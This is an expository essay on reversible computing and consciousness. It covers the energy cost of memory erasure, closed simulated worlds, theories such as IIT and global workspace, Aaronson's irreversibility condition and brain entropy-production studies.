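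A mind in a simulated environment can avoid most of the erasure that observation otherwise requires. The computer still holds the scene the mind has looked at, so it can reverse the mind's measurements and then uncompute the scene. Another contributor to *Negentropy Overrated?* imagines a person in a virtual world that the computer regularly returns to its starting state. Only the changes in the person use up negentropy, however complicated the world is.

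The person's memories are among those changes. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes an estimate of their size by Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and took tests minutes or days later. He compared their scores with those of people who had not seen or heard the material. People remembered about two bits per second of study, whatever the material. At that rate, a lifetime's memories come to somewhat more than a billion bits.

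Landauer thought the estimate was accurate only to within a factor of ten, and it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. Zheng and Meister get a higher ceiling of 30 billion bits by imagining someone who memorises at a champion's speed for 100 years without sleeping.

At first, new memories take up blank space. Once that space is full, the mind has to forget something whenever it learns something new. Zheng and Meister calculate that the brain's synapses could hold at most 5 × 10¹⁴ bits. If an emulation had this much blank memory and used it perfectly, it could store two bits a second for about eight million years before running out of space.

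The mind uses negentropy at the same rate before and after its memory fills up. While there is space, it uses up two blank bits a second, and afterwards it must erase two bits a second to make room. A larger memory delays the erasures but doesn't reduce the total negentropy used. Earley adds that when energy is scarce, minds that share a pool of memory may need extra energy to take memory from it and return it.

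Uncomputing a memory would avoid the erasure, but the mind would also have to reverse every thought that depended on it. Someone who uncomputed a whole day would return to the state they were in that morning. A mind that keeps learning from its experiences must therefore keep using energy to erase information, though two bits a second is far fewer than a billion.

### A closed world

The remaining case is a simulated world that contains the mind and everything it interacts with, and receives no outside input. If the rules of this world are reversible, each state has exactly one predecessor and one successor. The computer can then replace each state with the next without keeping a record or erasing anything.

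Simulating a world with reversible rules also avoids the extra time and memory that Bennett's methods need. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Michael Frank said a computer can simulate a reversible physical system without a substantial increase in memory or operations. If the world's rules lose information, the computer has to go back to repeated blocks and erasures.

Reversible rules are easy to construct. *Analytic model of thermalization* (2017) describes a standard method for cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that change according to a fixed rule. The method applies the rule to the present row, then combines the result with the previous row to produce the next one. Any two successive rows then determine the entire past and future. This works even if the original rule loses information, although the new automaton behaves differently from the original.

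A finite world of this kind has a limited number of possible states, so it must eventually return to one it has been in before. The first state to recur must be the starting state, because any other would have two different predecessors, one for each time it occurred. The world therefore moves round a closed loop of states.

The length of the loop varies widely. *Analytic model of thermalization* notes that every rule of the type it studies has some very short loops, because a pattern that repeats across the row still does so after each step. At the other extreme, *Complete ergodicity in one-dimensional reversible cellular automata* (2024) identifies rules that take n cells, each with k possible values, through all kⁿ arrangements before any recurs.

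*Phase space classification of an Ising Cellular Automaton* (2019) discusses a simple model in which N particles move between two containers and take about 2ᴺ steps to return to an unusual starting state. At a billion steps a second, this would take about 585 years for 64 particles and more than 10²⁸⁴ years for 1,000. A world large enough to contain a mind could take far longer to return to its starting state.

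For most of a long loop, however, the simulated world might contain no mind. *Statistical Mechanics of Surjective Cellular Automata* (2013) describes reversible automata that settle into an equilibrium where their large-scale properties stop changing. A simulated person who needed food or warmth could not live in such a state. The world can run down this way even though the computer erases nothing, just as a sealed room reaches an even temperature although its molecules move reversibly.

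The computer could run the simulation back to its starting state before the simulated world ran down, again without erasing anything. This leaves open whether repeating the cycle would add any experience. A designer could also choose rules that keep some structures intact for ever.

Of the three cases, the closed world needs the least energy. The computer still needs energy to overcome friction and correct hardware errors, but nothing the mind sees, thinks or remembers requires an erasure. Its inhabitants can also leave a result for people outside. *Negentropy Overrated?* points out that copying out a terabyte document uses up only a terabyte of blank memory, however many people worked on it and however long they took.

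## Can a conscious process be logically reversible?

People in a closed simulated world with reversible rules would presumably still forget things, even though two different states of their world never lead to the same next state. Whether their minds are logically reversible depends on whether "state" means a state of mind, a state of the program, or the exact physical state of the machine and its surroundings.

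### Mental states, programs and physics

Transitions between mental states look many-to-one. Someone who notices that it is raining may have been thinking about lunch or an unpaid bill a moment earlier, and the thought of rain need not reveal which. People also forget, so different pasts can lead to the same state of mind.

The basic laws of physics are one-to-one, except perhaps in the disputed case of quantum measurement, meaning that the complete present state of an isolated system fixes both its past and its future. *Embracing the Laws of Physics* (2018) points out that these laws fit badly with the usual models of computation, whose basic operations lose information. *More is Not Just Different, its Causal* (Walker, 2016) raises the same puzzle about the brain, which seems to contain irreversible logic operations even though its particles obey reversible laws.

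A program can be logically reversible or irreversible. Almost nobody designs programs to be reversible, according to *A Structural Approach to Reversible Computation* (2011), and reversible programs are difficult to write by hand.

Suppose an emulation looks up a seven-digit telephone number, dials it and then forgets it completely. Forgetting merges ten million possible states of mind into one. An ordinary computer erases the number, about 23 bits, and releases at least 6.7 × 10⁻²⁰ J of heat at room temperature. A reversible computer instead moves the number into a record that the emulation cannot consult.

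| What counts as a state | Possibilities before forgetting | Possibilities afterwards | Logically reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The emulation's state of mind | 10 million | 1 | No |
| The ordinary program | 10 million | 1 | No |
| The reversible program with its record | 10 million | 10 million | Yes |
| Either machine with its surroundings, down to the last particle | Every possible arrangement | Just as many | Yes |

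A single state of mind therefore corresponds to a whole group of machine states. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) sets out conditions under which such a grouping belongs to the machine itself and is not just an observer's invention. One condition is that the present group and the input together determine the next group. The forgetful emulation meets this condition while the computer runs forwards, because its next thought is the same whichever number is in the record. If the computer later ran backwards, the ten million machine states would lead back to ten million different numbers, so they would no longer behave as one state.

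### The argument from Bennett's method

In a message to an online discussion, Corbin (2001), in *Reversible Computation and Experience*, gave a short argument that reversible machines could be conscious. All the functionalists he knew agreed that a Turing machine running the right program would be conscious, and Bennett had shown that a reversible machine can carry out any computation. Written out in steps, the argument is:

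1. Experience depends only on how a process is organised at some level.
2. Bennett's method of adding a record to an ordinary program preserves the organisation at that level.
3. If the ordinary program has experiences, the reversible version therefore has the same ones.

Kanai and Ma prove that if experience depends only on a system's own causal organisation, then a second system with the same organisation has the same experiences. They acknowledge that the proof follows almost immediately from the definitions. The difficulty is deciding whether experience does depend only on organisation, and what counts as the same organisation.

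In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson remarks that we have no experience of reversible consciousnesses, and he explores the possibility that a mind must cause irreversible physical change. Daniel Freeman, a reader of the talk, replied by imagining a sealed, reversible simulation of two copies of himself talking to each other. He could not see how the conversation would feel any different to the copies than it would to him. This is a natural reaction for a functionalist, but Freeman assumes that organisation is what matters for consciousness, so his reply cannot persuade anyone who doubts that.

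### Does the method preserve the organisation?

Some ways of reproducing a mind's behaviour drastically change the mind's organisation. Aaronson describes a lookup table that lists a brain's response to every possible sequence of stimuli. He also describes a brain simulation that runs entirely on encrypted data, with the only key hidden in another galaxy. Someone without the key would see only random strings turning into other random strings.

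Kanai and Ma require the copy to change as the original does under every relevant input and disturbance, and to have internal parts that correspond to the original's. A film of a brain fails because it would show the same events whatever happened around the projector. A lookup table can give all the right answers and still fail because it may have no part that works like a particular memory or feeling.

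Bennett's method is a much easier case. It takes the working memory through the original states in the original order, apart from splitting each step in two, and no one needs a key to find those states. If something disturbs a value in the working memory, later steps change as they would have in the ordinary program.

Some theories of consciousness treat feedback as essential, and a small example from Kanai and Ma shows that a machine can have feedback without erasing anything. The machine has two bits, x and y, and an input bit u. At each step, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of the old x and u was 1. Each bit affects the other, which creates a feedback loop. The machine is also logically reversible if the input is known. With u held at 1, for example, the pair xy runs through 00, 01, 11 and 10 and then returns to 00.

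Kanai and Ma compare the looped machine with a circuit that computes every new value of x and y in a fresh component and never overwrites an old one. The two produce identical outputs, but in the second circuit no single component represents y throughout. To hold y at 0 for ten steps, an experimenter would have to clamp one component of the looped machine and ten of the other circuit. Kanai and Ma conclude that the two have different internal organisations.

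This matters because never overwriting anything is the simplest way to avoid erasure. If experience requires lasting parts that keep influencing each other, a reversible computer built like the second circuit might not be conscious. Bennett's machine preserves the loop because it reuses the same working memory at every step and keeps its record separately.

### Does the hidden record change the mind?

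The record is not completely separate from the mind. A reversible machine can clear a bit of the emulation's memory by swapping it with a blank bit from the record. The memory then holds a 0, but it would hold a 1 if the record had supplied a 1.

No design can remove this influence altogether. Suppose two states of mind lead to the same next state whatever the record contains, and the record has R possible contents. Then 2R states of the whole machine must lead into only R, so some of them merge and the machine isn't reversible. A finite reversible machine can therefore forget only if part of the record is blank at the time.

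This dependence probably makes no difference to the argument. Kanai and Ma define functional states over the states a machine can actually reach, and in normal operation the unused part of the record is always blank. Brains depend on their surroundings in a similar way. If physics is one-to-one, the information in a forgotten telephone number passes into the surrounding molecules, and some extraordinarily unlikely arrangement of those molecules would have made the brain do something else. If this kind of dependence ruled out experience, it would rule it out in brains too.

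Unlike an ordinary computer, a reversible one can also run backwards. Does that ability matter if no one ever uses it? The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a related problem in 1989, when he asked how idle machinery that would act only in other circumstances could affect present experience. Kanai and Ma answer that a part matters only if it helps to produce the system's present state. By this standard, old entries in the record and the controls for reversing the machine make no difference, because they do nothing while it runs forwards.

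Integrated information theory identifies experience with a system's physical power to affect itself. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that even an inactive element counts, because its being off also constrains what the system can do. But in the version of the theory that Marshall, Grasso and colleagues set out in *System Integrated Information* (2023), every part of a conscious system must both affect the rest and respond to it. An old record entry with no present route back to the working memory would therefore not be part of the mind.

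### Theories about functional roles

Global workspace theory holds that many specialised processes in the brain compete for access to a shared workspace. The winner's content becomes conscious when the workspace broadcasts it to the others, which can then use it for speech, memory and action. Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious when the mind represents itself as being in that state. Both theories require a system to perform certain functions, and a reversible machine can perform them.

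Competition for the workspace doesn't require erasure, even though the losing contents disappear from view. Suppose four signals of ten bits each compete. An ordinary program can keep the winner and overwrite the other 30 bits, but a reversible program moves them into its record, along with two bits that show which signal won. It sends the winner to the other processes by copying it reversibly into blank memory. A higher-order monitor can write its description of another state into blank memory in the same way.

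The theories allow the losing signals to remain in the machine, as long as those signals have no access to the workspace.

Kanai and Ma suggest looking for a workspace by disturbing the parts that might form it and observing the effects on memory, speech and control of action. During a forward run, Bennett's version of a program would respond to these tests as the original would. If either theory is right about what makes a state conscious, logical reversibility does not prevent a process from being conscious.

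### Integrated information theory

The answer is more complicated under integrated information theory (IIT), where consciousness depends on the physical machine rather than the program. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) stresses that simulating a brain's feedback and integration does not give a serial computer the brain's cause-effect structure. Under this theory, the second premise fails for most computers because a program can be preserved while the physical structure is not.

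Irreversibility would not help a machine to meet the theory's requirements. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, measure the strength of a system's causal connections by its effective information. They put the system into each of its possible states equally often and ask how many bits the next state carries about the one before. Noise lowers the figure, and so does degeneracy, the merging of several causes into one effect. For a system of two bits, the results are:

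| How the four states change | Effective information |
|---|---|
| Each leads to a different state | 2 bits |
| Three lead to one state and the fourth to another | 0.81 bits |
| All four lead to the same state | 0 bits |
| Each leads to a random state | 0 bits |

Hoel and his co-authors describe the best case as "complete causal reversibility". In *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2024) explicitly compare this property with reversible computing. They distinguish the property from the weaker statistical sense of "time-reversible", which concerns the overall distribution of states and does not require each state to have a single predecessor.

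Effective information also bears on which level of description matters. A reversible machine with N states has log₂ N bits of effective information, the most that N states allow. Any coarser description has fewer states, so it has less. If experience belonged to the level with the most effective information, it would belong to the whole machine, including its record, rather than to the forgetful mind. But the same problem would arise for a brain if its underlying physics were one-to-one. Walker asks whether higher levels can still have more causal power when the analysis starts from the deepest layers of reality.

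IIT does not choose a level in this way, because it also requires integration. Integration is how much causal power over itself a system would lose from the least damaging cut between its parts. Four separate NOT gates have four bits of effective information but no integration, because no connections link them.

Marshall, Grasso and their co-authors show how merging states affects a network of four connected units. When each of its 16 states had a single cause, their measure of how well the present state specified its cause was 4. They then made one unit behave exactly like another, so that two earlier states could have led to the present one, a case of degeneracy. The present state now narrowed 16 possible causes to two, which is 3 bits of information, and the measure halved this to 1.5 because the two causes were equally likely. They conclude that low degeneracy is necessary but not sufficient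 for high integrated information. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* gives a larger example, in which a noisy network of six units with a bottleneck breaks up into one pair and four single units.

Conventional computers do badly for a different reason. *Consciousness* (2014) argues that a computer simulating a brain would probably break up into many tiny systems, because each digital component connects to only a few others. Reversible gates would not obviously change this, since a Toffoli gate has only three inputs and three outputs. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) adds that software makes no difference to whether a computer is conscious, but that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious. Such a brain could presumably use reversible parts, if engineers could connect them densely enough.

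What IIT implies about computers depends on which physical units one analyses. Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2018) found in *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* that a system can have more integrated information when one treats groups of components as single units and ignores what happens inside them. Some of a reversible machine's record might then be hidden inside larger units, but nobody seems to have done the calculation for such a machine. Kanai and Ma question whether analysis should start from hardware components. They also do not assume IIT's rule that overlapping systems at different levels cannot all be conscious. Without that rule, a simulated mind could have experience at its own level, whatever was true of the chips running it.

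Experiments have not settled which theory is right. Scientific American reports that a contest between IIT and global workspace theory produced partly conflicting evidence and no winner.

### Views that tie experience to life

Other views deny that the right organisation is enough for consciousness. Seth gives reasons in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* to doubt that computation is sufficient. On the biological view that Kanai and Ma attribute to him, experience may depend on metabolism, cell membranes or the way an organism maintains itself. If it does, an emulation would have no experience, whether it ran on a reversible computer or an ordinary one.

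Kanai and Ma reply that a defender of this view has to explain what metabolism contributes. If metabolism plays a causal role that another material could play, a machine might play it too. If the continual use of energy itself is what matters, a machine that used almost none could lack something essential even if its program were perfect.

Belrose (2026) argues in *AIs are not people* that living things learn and forget irreversibly, whereas software can be copied, reset or restored from a backup.

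This objection applies to ordinary computers too. They erase bits constantly, yet an operator with a backup can return a program to exactly the state it was in yesterday. Belrose's objection depends on whether anyone can recover the past state of the whole individual, and a backup makes that possible even when the computer is not logically reversible.

Scientists can disagree about what consciousness is and still doubt that computers have it. Tononi is a leading proponent of IIT and Seth favours a biological account, but in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, Seth, Block and Tononi (2026) argue that intelligence alone is not enough for subjective experience. In *Unconscious by default*, Fleming (2026) finds confident claims dubious, whether that AI is obviously not conscious or that it probably already is.

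The physics of reversible computing cannot settle this dispute. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* applies that physics to minds only on the assumption that consciousness can be reduced to computation, which it acknowledges may be wrong. On that assumption, a mind can forget a telephone number while the computer running it erases no information.

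## The argument that consciousness needs irreversible physical change

If organisation is all that matters, a reversible computer can have a mind. In his 2014 talk, Aaronson explored the idea that a conscious system must also take part in the arrow of time, the one-way change in the world that goes with rising entropy. Besides carrying out suitable computations, it would have to continually amplify microscopic fluctuations into large, lasting records, a condition that a perfectly reversible computer would fail.

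The amplification involves decoherence, the spread of information about a quantum system into its surroundings. An isolated particle can be in a superposition, a combination of two states such as spin up and spin down, and experimenters can detect that both parts are present. Once light or air molecules have carried off information about the spin, experimenters could detect both parts only by gathering every photon and molecule involved and reversing what happened to each, which nobody can do in practice.

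Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, describes how the process might unfold in a brain, starting with a single photon. An electron absorbs the photon, and this shifts a few molecules beside a sodium channel, one of the pores that control whether a neuron fires. The channel opens, the neuron fires, other neurons fire in response, and the person makes a different decision. Aaronson leaves open whether this would take seconds, hours or days.

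Aaronson offers the proposal as speculation. He called the talk entertainment and said he had no argument from first principles that convinced him. Under the proposal, the condition is necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, since single particles also decohere.

### The puzzles it would settle

The case for the condition is that it would settle several puzzles about copied and simulated minds:

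| Puzzle | Answer under the condition |
|---|---|
| A scanner sends a description of your brain to Mars, where a machine builds a copy. Will you wake up there? | No, because the copy's microscopic state has no direct causal link to yours. |
| A computer runs a brain simulation three times and takes a majority vote to catch errors. Are there three minds? | Only if the three runs amplify different fluctuations. |
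| Everyone on Earth plays the part of one neuron by passing slips of paper. Is there an extra mind? | No, if the slips of paper fully describe the process. |
| A computer simulates a brain in encrypted form. Is there a mind that nobody can find? | The case may be impossible, because the fluctuations would not be encrypted. |
| A quantum computer simulates a brain and then undoes the simulation. Was there a mind? | No, because the computer has to prevent decoherence to be able to undo it. |
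| Particles in the distant future come together by chance as a brain with your memories. Could you be that brain? | No, because such a brain takes no part in the arrow of time. |

Aaronson adds a stranger case, in which a quantum computer puts a yes-or-no question to a simulated brain while hardly ever running the simulation. For example, it might make 1,000 queries, each with a one-in-a-million probability of activating the simulation. The total probability is then about one in a thousand, yet the operator can learn that the answer is yes. If consciousness needs irreversible physical change, this produces no experience, because the computer must again prevent decoherence.

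The view's ability to settle these puzzles is weak evidence for it, because other views can settle them too. A functionalist can accept without contradiction that the copy on Mars has a mind and that three separate runs produce three minds, though these answers may be uncomfortable.

### Why ordinary computers fail too

Almost every large object amplifies some fluctuations and produces entropy, so a reader of the talk asked whether the condition excludes anything. Aaronson answered that the amplification must be inseparable from what the system does. A laptop erases bits and gets hot, but its calculations don't depend on the microscopic details of the heat. Anyone who measured the voltages on its transistors could build a second laptop that responded to everything the same way.

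Aaronson calls this kind of description a "clean digital abstraction layer". An outside observer could in principle obtain it without destroying the system and use it to predict very accurately what the system would do in given surroundings. Quantum uncertainty enters the description only as random noise with known statistics. A Geiger counter and a computer with a quantum random number generator both have such a layer.

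Ordinary digital computers therefore fail Aaronson's condition however much heat they release, and if the condition is correct, they cannot suffer. If experience required only some irreversible change, digital suffering would be possible but would use energy, so a finite energy supply would limit how much could occur.

Scientists do not know whether a brain has such a layer. Aaronson quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch as saying that nobody yet knows how much of the randomness in neurons comes from quantum fluctuations and how much from ordinary thermal motion. Another neuroscientist, Haim Sompolinsky, doubts that such fluctuations matter for thought but does not rule out that they sometimes affect people's choices.

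A successful emulation of a particular person could refute the proposal. If engineers could scan someone without harm and then predict that person's behaviour as well as physics allows, that would show that the brain has a clean digital layer. Aaronson says he would then give up the condition. A program that only behaved like a human being would not refute the proposal, because it would not have to predict any particular person's behaviour.

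Engineers might also build machines that meet the condition. Their parts would have to be as exposed to microscopic accidents as neurons are, so no two machines would behave identically and nobody could copy one exactly. Such machines might be able to suffer, and making their records would use energy.

In *Can computers become conscious?*, a 2016 talk replying to the physicist Roger Penrose, Aaronson still held the view tentatively. He suggested that deleting five of ten copies of an AI program would be at most a minor offence. Under this view, deleting the last copy might not be murder either, but he said he would keep it to be safe.

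### Mirrors, photons and the far future

The first objection to the 2014 talk came from a reader who signed as wolfgang. He or she asked whether a perfectly reversible quantum computer that is thinking would suddenly become conscious if a single photon escaped into space. Aaronson replied that decoherence is not sufficient for consciousness, and that one photon carries away too little information to matter in any plausible version of the idea, though he did not say how much would matter.

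Wolfgang then imagined a channel through which enough photons could escape to make the computer conscious. A mirror at the end of the channel either returns the photons or lets them leave for good, depending on whether a radioactive atom decays. If they return, the operator can undo everything the computer has done. Aaronson was inclined to say that the computer is not conscious in either case, because the operator could have recovered the photons.

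Aaronson accepted an odd consequence of this answer. If aliens could enclose the Earth in a perfect mirror without cutting into anyone's brain, humans would fail the condition even if no aliens ever came. Since humans are conscious, the condition would then be wrong. He doubted that any mirror could last long enough, but his answer still makes present experience depend on what someone could do later. By the standard Kanai and Ma apply to idle machinery, a mirror that plays no part in producing a mind's present state should make no difference.

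The next objection concerns anti-de Sitter space, a theoretical closed universe whose outer boundary acts as a mirror. Every record there would eventually be undone, so under Aaronson's proposal nothing inside could be conscious. Aaronson replied that our universe appears to be different. Its expansion is accelerating, and most of the light now leaving the Earth will cross a horizon from which nobody can ever retrieve it. In 2016 he pointed out that his proposal depends on the 1998 discovery of this acceleration. If cosmologists overturned that discovery, he would abandon the condition rather than conclude that nobody had ever been conscious.

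Someone might therefore have to look billions of years ahead to find out whether a system meets the condition today. Aaronson accepted this in 2014. In 2016 he argued that this would defeat the proposal only if physicists needed to know which systems are conscious to answer ordinary physical questions, which they don't. But people who have to decide how to treat a machine need to know now whether it is conscious.

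A weaker condition, requiring only that the mind itself cannot undo its records, would avoid these difficulties. People sealed in a perfect mirror would meet this condition until their own waste heat killed them, long before the records came undone. But a mind simulated on a reversible computer could meet it too, if the simulation included a large room that absorbed the mind's waste heat. Aaronson therefore needs the stronger condition, which depends on cosmology, to exclude reversible minds.

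He also said he would be happy with a relative version, in which people inside a sealed simulation should regard each other as conscious, but the people running it should not regard them as conscious. On that version, there is no further fact about whether the simulated people are conscious. This is hard to accept for suffering, because whether the simulated people are in pain seems to matter to them, whatever anyone outside should think.

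Other physicists allow a reversible machine to be an observer. In *A “thoughtful” Local Friendliness no-go theorem*, Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel treat having thoughts as enough to make a system an observer. They propose an experiment in which a human-level AI running on a quantum computer would make an observation and the experimenters would then reverse it. The experiment would test several assumptions together and could not show by itself whether the AI had experiences.

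### A test using machines that have never heard of consciousness

An exact emulation of a philosopher would presumably talk about consciousness just as the philosopher does. If it lacked experience, its reasons for saying these things would have nothing to do with being conscious, and one might suspect that the philosopher's reasons don't either. Aaronson replied that a simple chatbot can also be programmed to claim consciousness, and that anyone who read the emulation's code could see how it produced each answer.

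Another reader, Dan Haffey, suggested raising simulated people from childhood without any mention of consciousness, to see whether they came up with the idea themselves. Aaronson suggested also comparing two groups, one that believed they were ordinary humans and one that knew they were programs and could experiment with copying themselves. He expected the first group to write much the same books about consciousness as humans do, and the second to hold very different opinions. He agreed that if both groups ended up as puzzled as humans are, the case for any deep difference between them and us would be seriously weakened.

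The experiment would test what leads people to believe they are conscious. It would be weaker evidence about who is conscious, since simulated people might change their opinions about experience without ceasing to have it.

### Memory and entropy

A separate argument starts from the fact that people remember the past and not the future. Aaronson gives the usual explanation that making a reliable record almost always increases entropy. The universe began with very low entropy, so records made today describe events closer to the Big Bang. If experience requires memory, even the brief memory needed to hear separate notes as a tune, then experience seems to require rising entropy too.

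A footprint is a simple example. When someone steps on sand, the grains rub together and turn the energy of the step into heat. If they lost no energy, they would spring back and leave no print. The sand must also be smooth beforehand, since nobody could pick out the print on a beach already covered in random dents.

A computer needs blank memory, the equivalent of smooth sand, to make a record. It can avoid most of the heat by copying slowly, as Bennett's magnetic device does, but it must still use one blank bit for each bit it records.

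In a closed simulated world, entropy can rise even if the computer running it erases nothing. A simulated foot can leave a print in simulated sand, and simulated people can remember who made it. Like us, they remember times closer to the orderly state in which their world began. The argument from memory therefore gives a reason to think that a mind needs an arrow of time in its own world, but it does not show that the hardware needs one.

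### Recordings of brain activity

If consciousness depends on irreversible change, one might expect to find more of it in conscious brains. Neuroscientists have tested whether recordings of brain activity look different when played backwards. They sort the activity into a small number of patterns and count the moves between them. If a brain moves from each pattern to any other as often as it moves back, the counts are the same whether the recording is played forwards or backwards.

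To measure the difference, they calculate

Σ Pᵢⱼ log₂(Pᵢⱼ/Pⱼᵢ),

where Pᵢⱼ is the share of all moves that go from pattern i to pattern j, and the sum runs over every pair. Suppose that a brain circulates among three patterns, with 60% of its moves going one way round and 40% the other. The formula gives 0.12 bits per move. With equal numbers of moves each way, it gives zero. Neuroscientists call the result entropy production, although they calculate it from a signal and do not measure heat.

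Sanz Perl, Bocaccio and colleagues (2020), in *Non-equilibrium brain dynamics as a signature of consciousness*, applied the formula to recordings from 128 electrodes on monkeys' brains. Entropy production was lower in sleep and under every drug than in waking. The sleep data came from 21 sessions with two monkeys, which were awake in eight of the sessions. Two monkeys received the anaesthetic propofol in four sessions, two received ketamine in four sessions, and four received ketamine with medetomidine in 11 sessions.

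Their human evidence is less direct. They fitted a computer model to brain scans of 15 subjects and used it to generate 30,000 time points for each brain region. Entropy production in these artificial recordings was lower for the two deeper stages of sleep and for both doses of propofol. The lightest stage of sleep did not differ significantly from waking.

*Broken detailed balance and entropy production in the human brain* (Lynn, Cornblath and colleagues, 2020) analyzed brain scans of 590 healthy, awake adults. It grouped the activity of 100 brain regions into eight patterns and compared rest with seven tasks. Every task produced more entropy than rest, and a task that involved moving parts of the body produced 20 times as much. A difficult memory task produced twice as much as an easy one with the same number of button presses. At rest the signal was almost symmetrical in time, even though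 the participants were fully conscious. Entropy production seems to follow effort at least as closely as it follows consciousness.

G-Guzmán, Sanz Perl and colleagues (2023), in *The lack of temporal brain dynamics asymmetry*, compared 13 healthy people with 55 brain-damaged patients. Of the patients, 31 were minimally conscious, with some signs of awareness, and 24 were unresponsive but sometimes opened their eyes. The researchers measured how well activity in one brain region predicted activity in another about two seconds later, then repeated the calculation on the reversed recording. The average difference between the two results was 0.0018 in healthy people, 0.00076 in minimally conscious patients and 0.00039 in unresponsive ones.

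The differences between groups were statistically significant, but individuals varied so much that the groups overlapped. Some of the difference between patients and healthy people could also come from the equipment. All the healthy people and 21 patients were in one scanner, which took an image every 2.4 seconds, while the other 34 patients were in a different scanner that took one every 2 seconds.

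Other conditions break the link with consciousness more clearly. The review *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) reports lower irreversibility under psychedelic drugs as well as in sleep and anaesthesia, although people who take psychedelics often have vivid experiences. *Response function as a quantitative measure of consciousness in brain dynamics* (2025) mentions a similar loss in Alzheimer's disease, which does not usually make people unconscious. The studies use different measures, but their results can be compared roughly:

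| State | Is the person or animal conscious? | Time-asymmetry of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Task involving movement (Lynn and colleagues) | Yes | 20 times as high as at rest |
| Psychedelic drugs (*Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics*) | Yes | Lower than normal |
| Lightest sleep (Sanz Perl and colleagues) | Partly | Not significantly different from waking |
| Deep sleep or anaesthesia (Sanz Perl and colleagues) | Little or not at all | Lower than waking |
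| Minimally conscious patients (G-Guzmán and colleagues) | At least at times | 42% of the healthy average |
| Unresponsive patients (G-Guzmán and colleagues) | No outward signs | 22% of the healthy average |

Asymmetry may help doctors to assess patients, but it does not reliably separate conscious brains from unconscious ones.

### Why an asymmetric signal does not show that bits are erased

Even a perfect match between asymmetry and consciousness would not show that conscious brains need to erase information. Kanai and Ma's two-bit machine cycles through 00, 01, 11 and 10. It never runs in reverse, so the formula gives an infinite result, yet the machine erases nothing. Another machine could replace a bit with the result of a new coin toss at every step. Its record would look the same in both directions, so the formula would give zero even though the machine erases a bit each time.

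Brain researchers sometimes connect temporal asymmetry with computation. *The temporal asymmetry of cortical dynamics as a signature of brain states* suggests that a brain area with a highly reversible signal contributes little to information processing. That may be true of brains, but it concerns the statistics of a signal, and one cannot tell from a recording of a few broad patterns whether the underlying process is logically reversible.

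The measure does have some connection with heat. Lynn and colleagues explain that the entropy calculated from a signal can set a lower bound on the physical entropy a system produces. This bound needs careful interpretation, because a planet circles its star in one direction while dissipating almost nothing. The bound is also far below the brain's actual energy use. Each movement in their experiment added about 0.07 bits, equivalent to 2 × 10⁻²² J at body temperature, while the brain uses about 20 J per second. Most of that energy powers processes the signal does not capture, and the heat they release need not come from erasing bits.

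Large-scale recordings can also miss irreversible activity altogether. Averaging over many cells can make a system far from equilibrium look as if it were in equilibrium. The cells of an anaesthetised brain keep pumping ions and burning sugar even when its overall activity looks nearly symmetrical.

### The missing rate

Suppose that experience does require irreversible change. Its energy cost then depends on how much change it needs each second, and neither Aaronson nor the brain studies give a figure. The possible rates cover an enormous range:

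| Irreversible bits per second | Reason for considering this rate | Minimum power at body temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | New long-term memories | 6 × 10⁻²¹ W |
| 1 million | Arbitrary example | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ W |
| 1 billion | Raw input from the senses | 3 × 10⁻¹² W |
| 7 × 10²¹ | The most that a brain's power supply allows | 20 W |

If consciousness required erasing a million bits a second, the energy that a neuron dissipates in firing once would be enough to meet this requirement for about 39 hours. A requirement near this rate would hardly limit how much experience a civilisation could have.

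Aaronson infers that at most about 10¹²² interesting events of any kind can happen before the observable universe reaches equilibrium, because it can hold only about that many bits. If each irreversible bit counted as one event, a single mind using a million such bits a second could continue for about 3 × 10¹⁰⁸ years.

Aaronson requires fluctuations to grow into large, stable records, each of which may take far more energy than erasing one bit. If each record took as much energy as a neuron dissipates when it fires, making a million a second would take about 0.4 milliwatts, and a human brain uses nearly 50,000 times as much.

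## Whether running a mind backwards repeats the experience

A reversible computer clears its record by running backwards, which takes a mind running on it through the same states in the opposite order. Aaronson lists three views of what the mind experiences. It might have the same thoughts and feelings again. It might have a different experience because the order is reversed. Or it might have no experience in either direction, because computing something and then uncomputing it changes nothing overall.

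The mind can't tell us whether running it backwards repeated the experience, because a perfect reversal removes its memory of the run. Aaronson retells a story by the physicist John Preskill about an intelligent quantum computer that has just factored a huge number. People ask whether it felt itself branch into parallel copies. It replies that it might have known before, but now it can't remember.

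The computer's return to its starting state does not show that there was no experience along the way. Someone who walks to a shop and back ends up at home, but has still been to the shop. The computer likewise passes through every state of the mind, and an operator who stopped it halfway would find the mind there. Bennett's method also leaves a net change, because the machine copies out an answer before it runs backwards. If a run lacked experience only because it had no net effect, copying out a single bit would be enough to restore the experience.

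### Corbin's argument from symmetry

Corbin argued in 2001 that a machine would be just as conscious of an experience, and enjoy it just as much, while uncalculating it (running the calculation backwards) as while calculating it. He was answering a correspondent called Hal, who doubted that the question meant anything and wanted to "un-ask" it. Corbin reasoned that uncalculating is exactly what would happen if the arrow of time pointed the other way. He held that the arrow's direction is symmetrical, and that there is no outside viewpoint from which to say that it points one way now and the other way later.

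The argument works best for a whole universe. If every particle retraced its path, all clocks and memories would reverse too, and nobody could notice. But when a computer runs backwards, everything around it carries on as usual. Its operators get older, and its power supply keeps turning energy into heat. Someone watching with a clock could therefore tell that the mind was reaching its afternoon before its morning.

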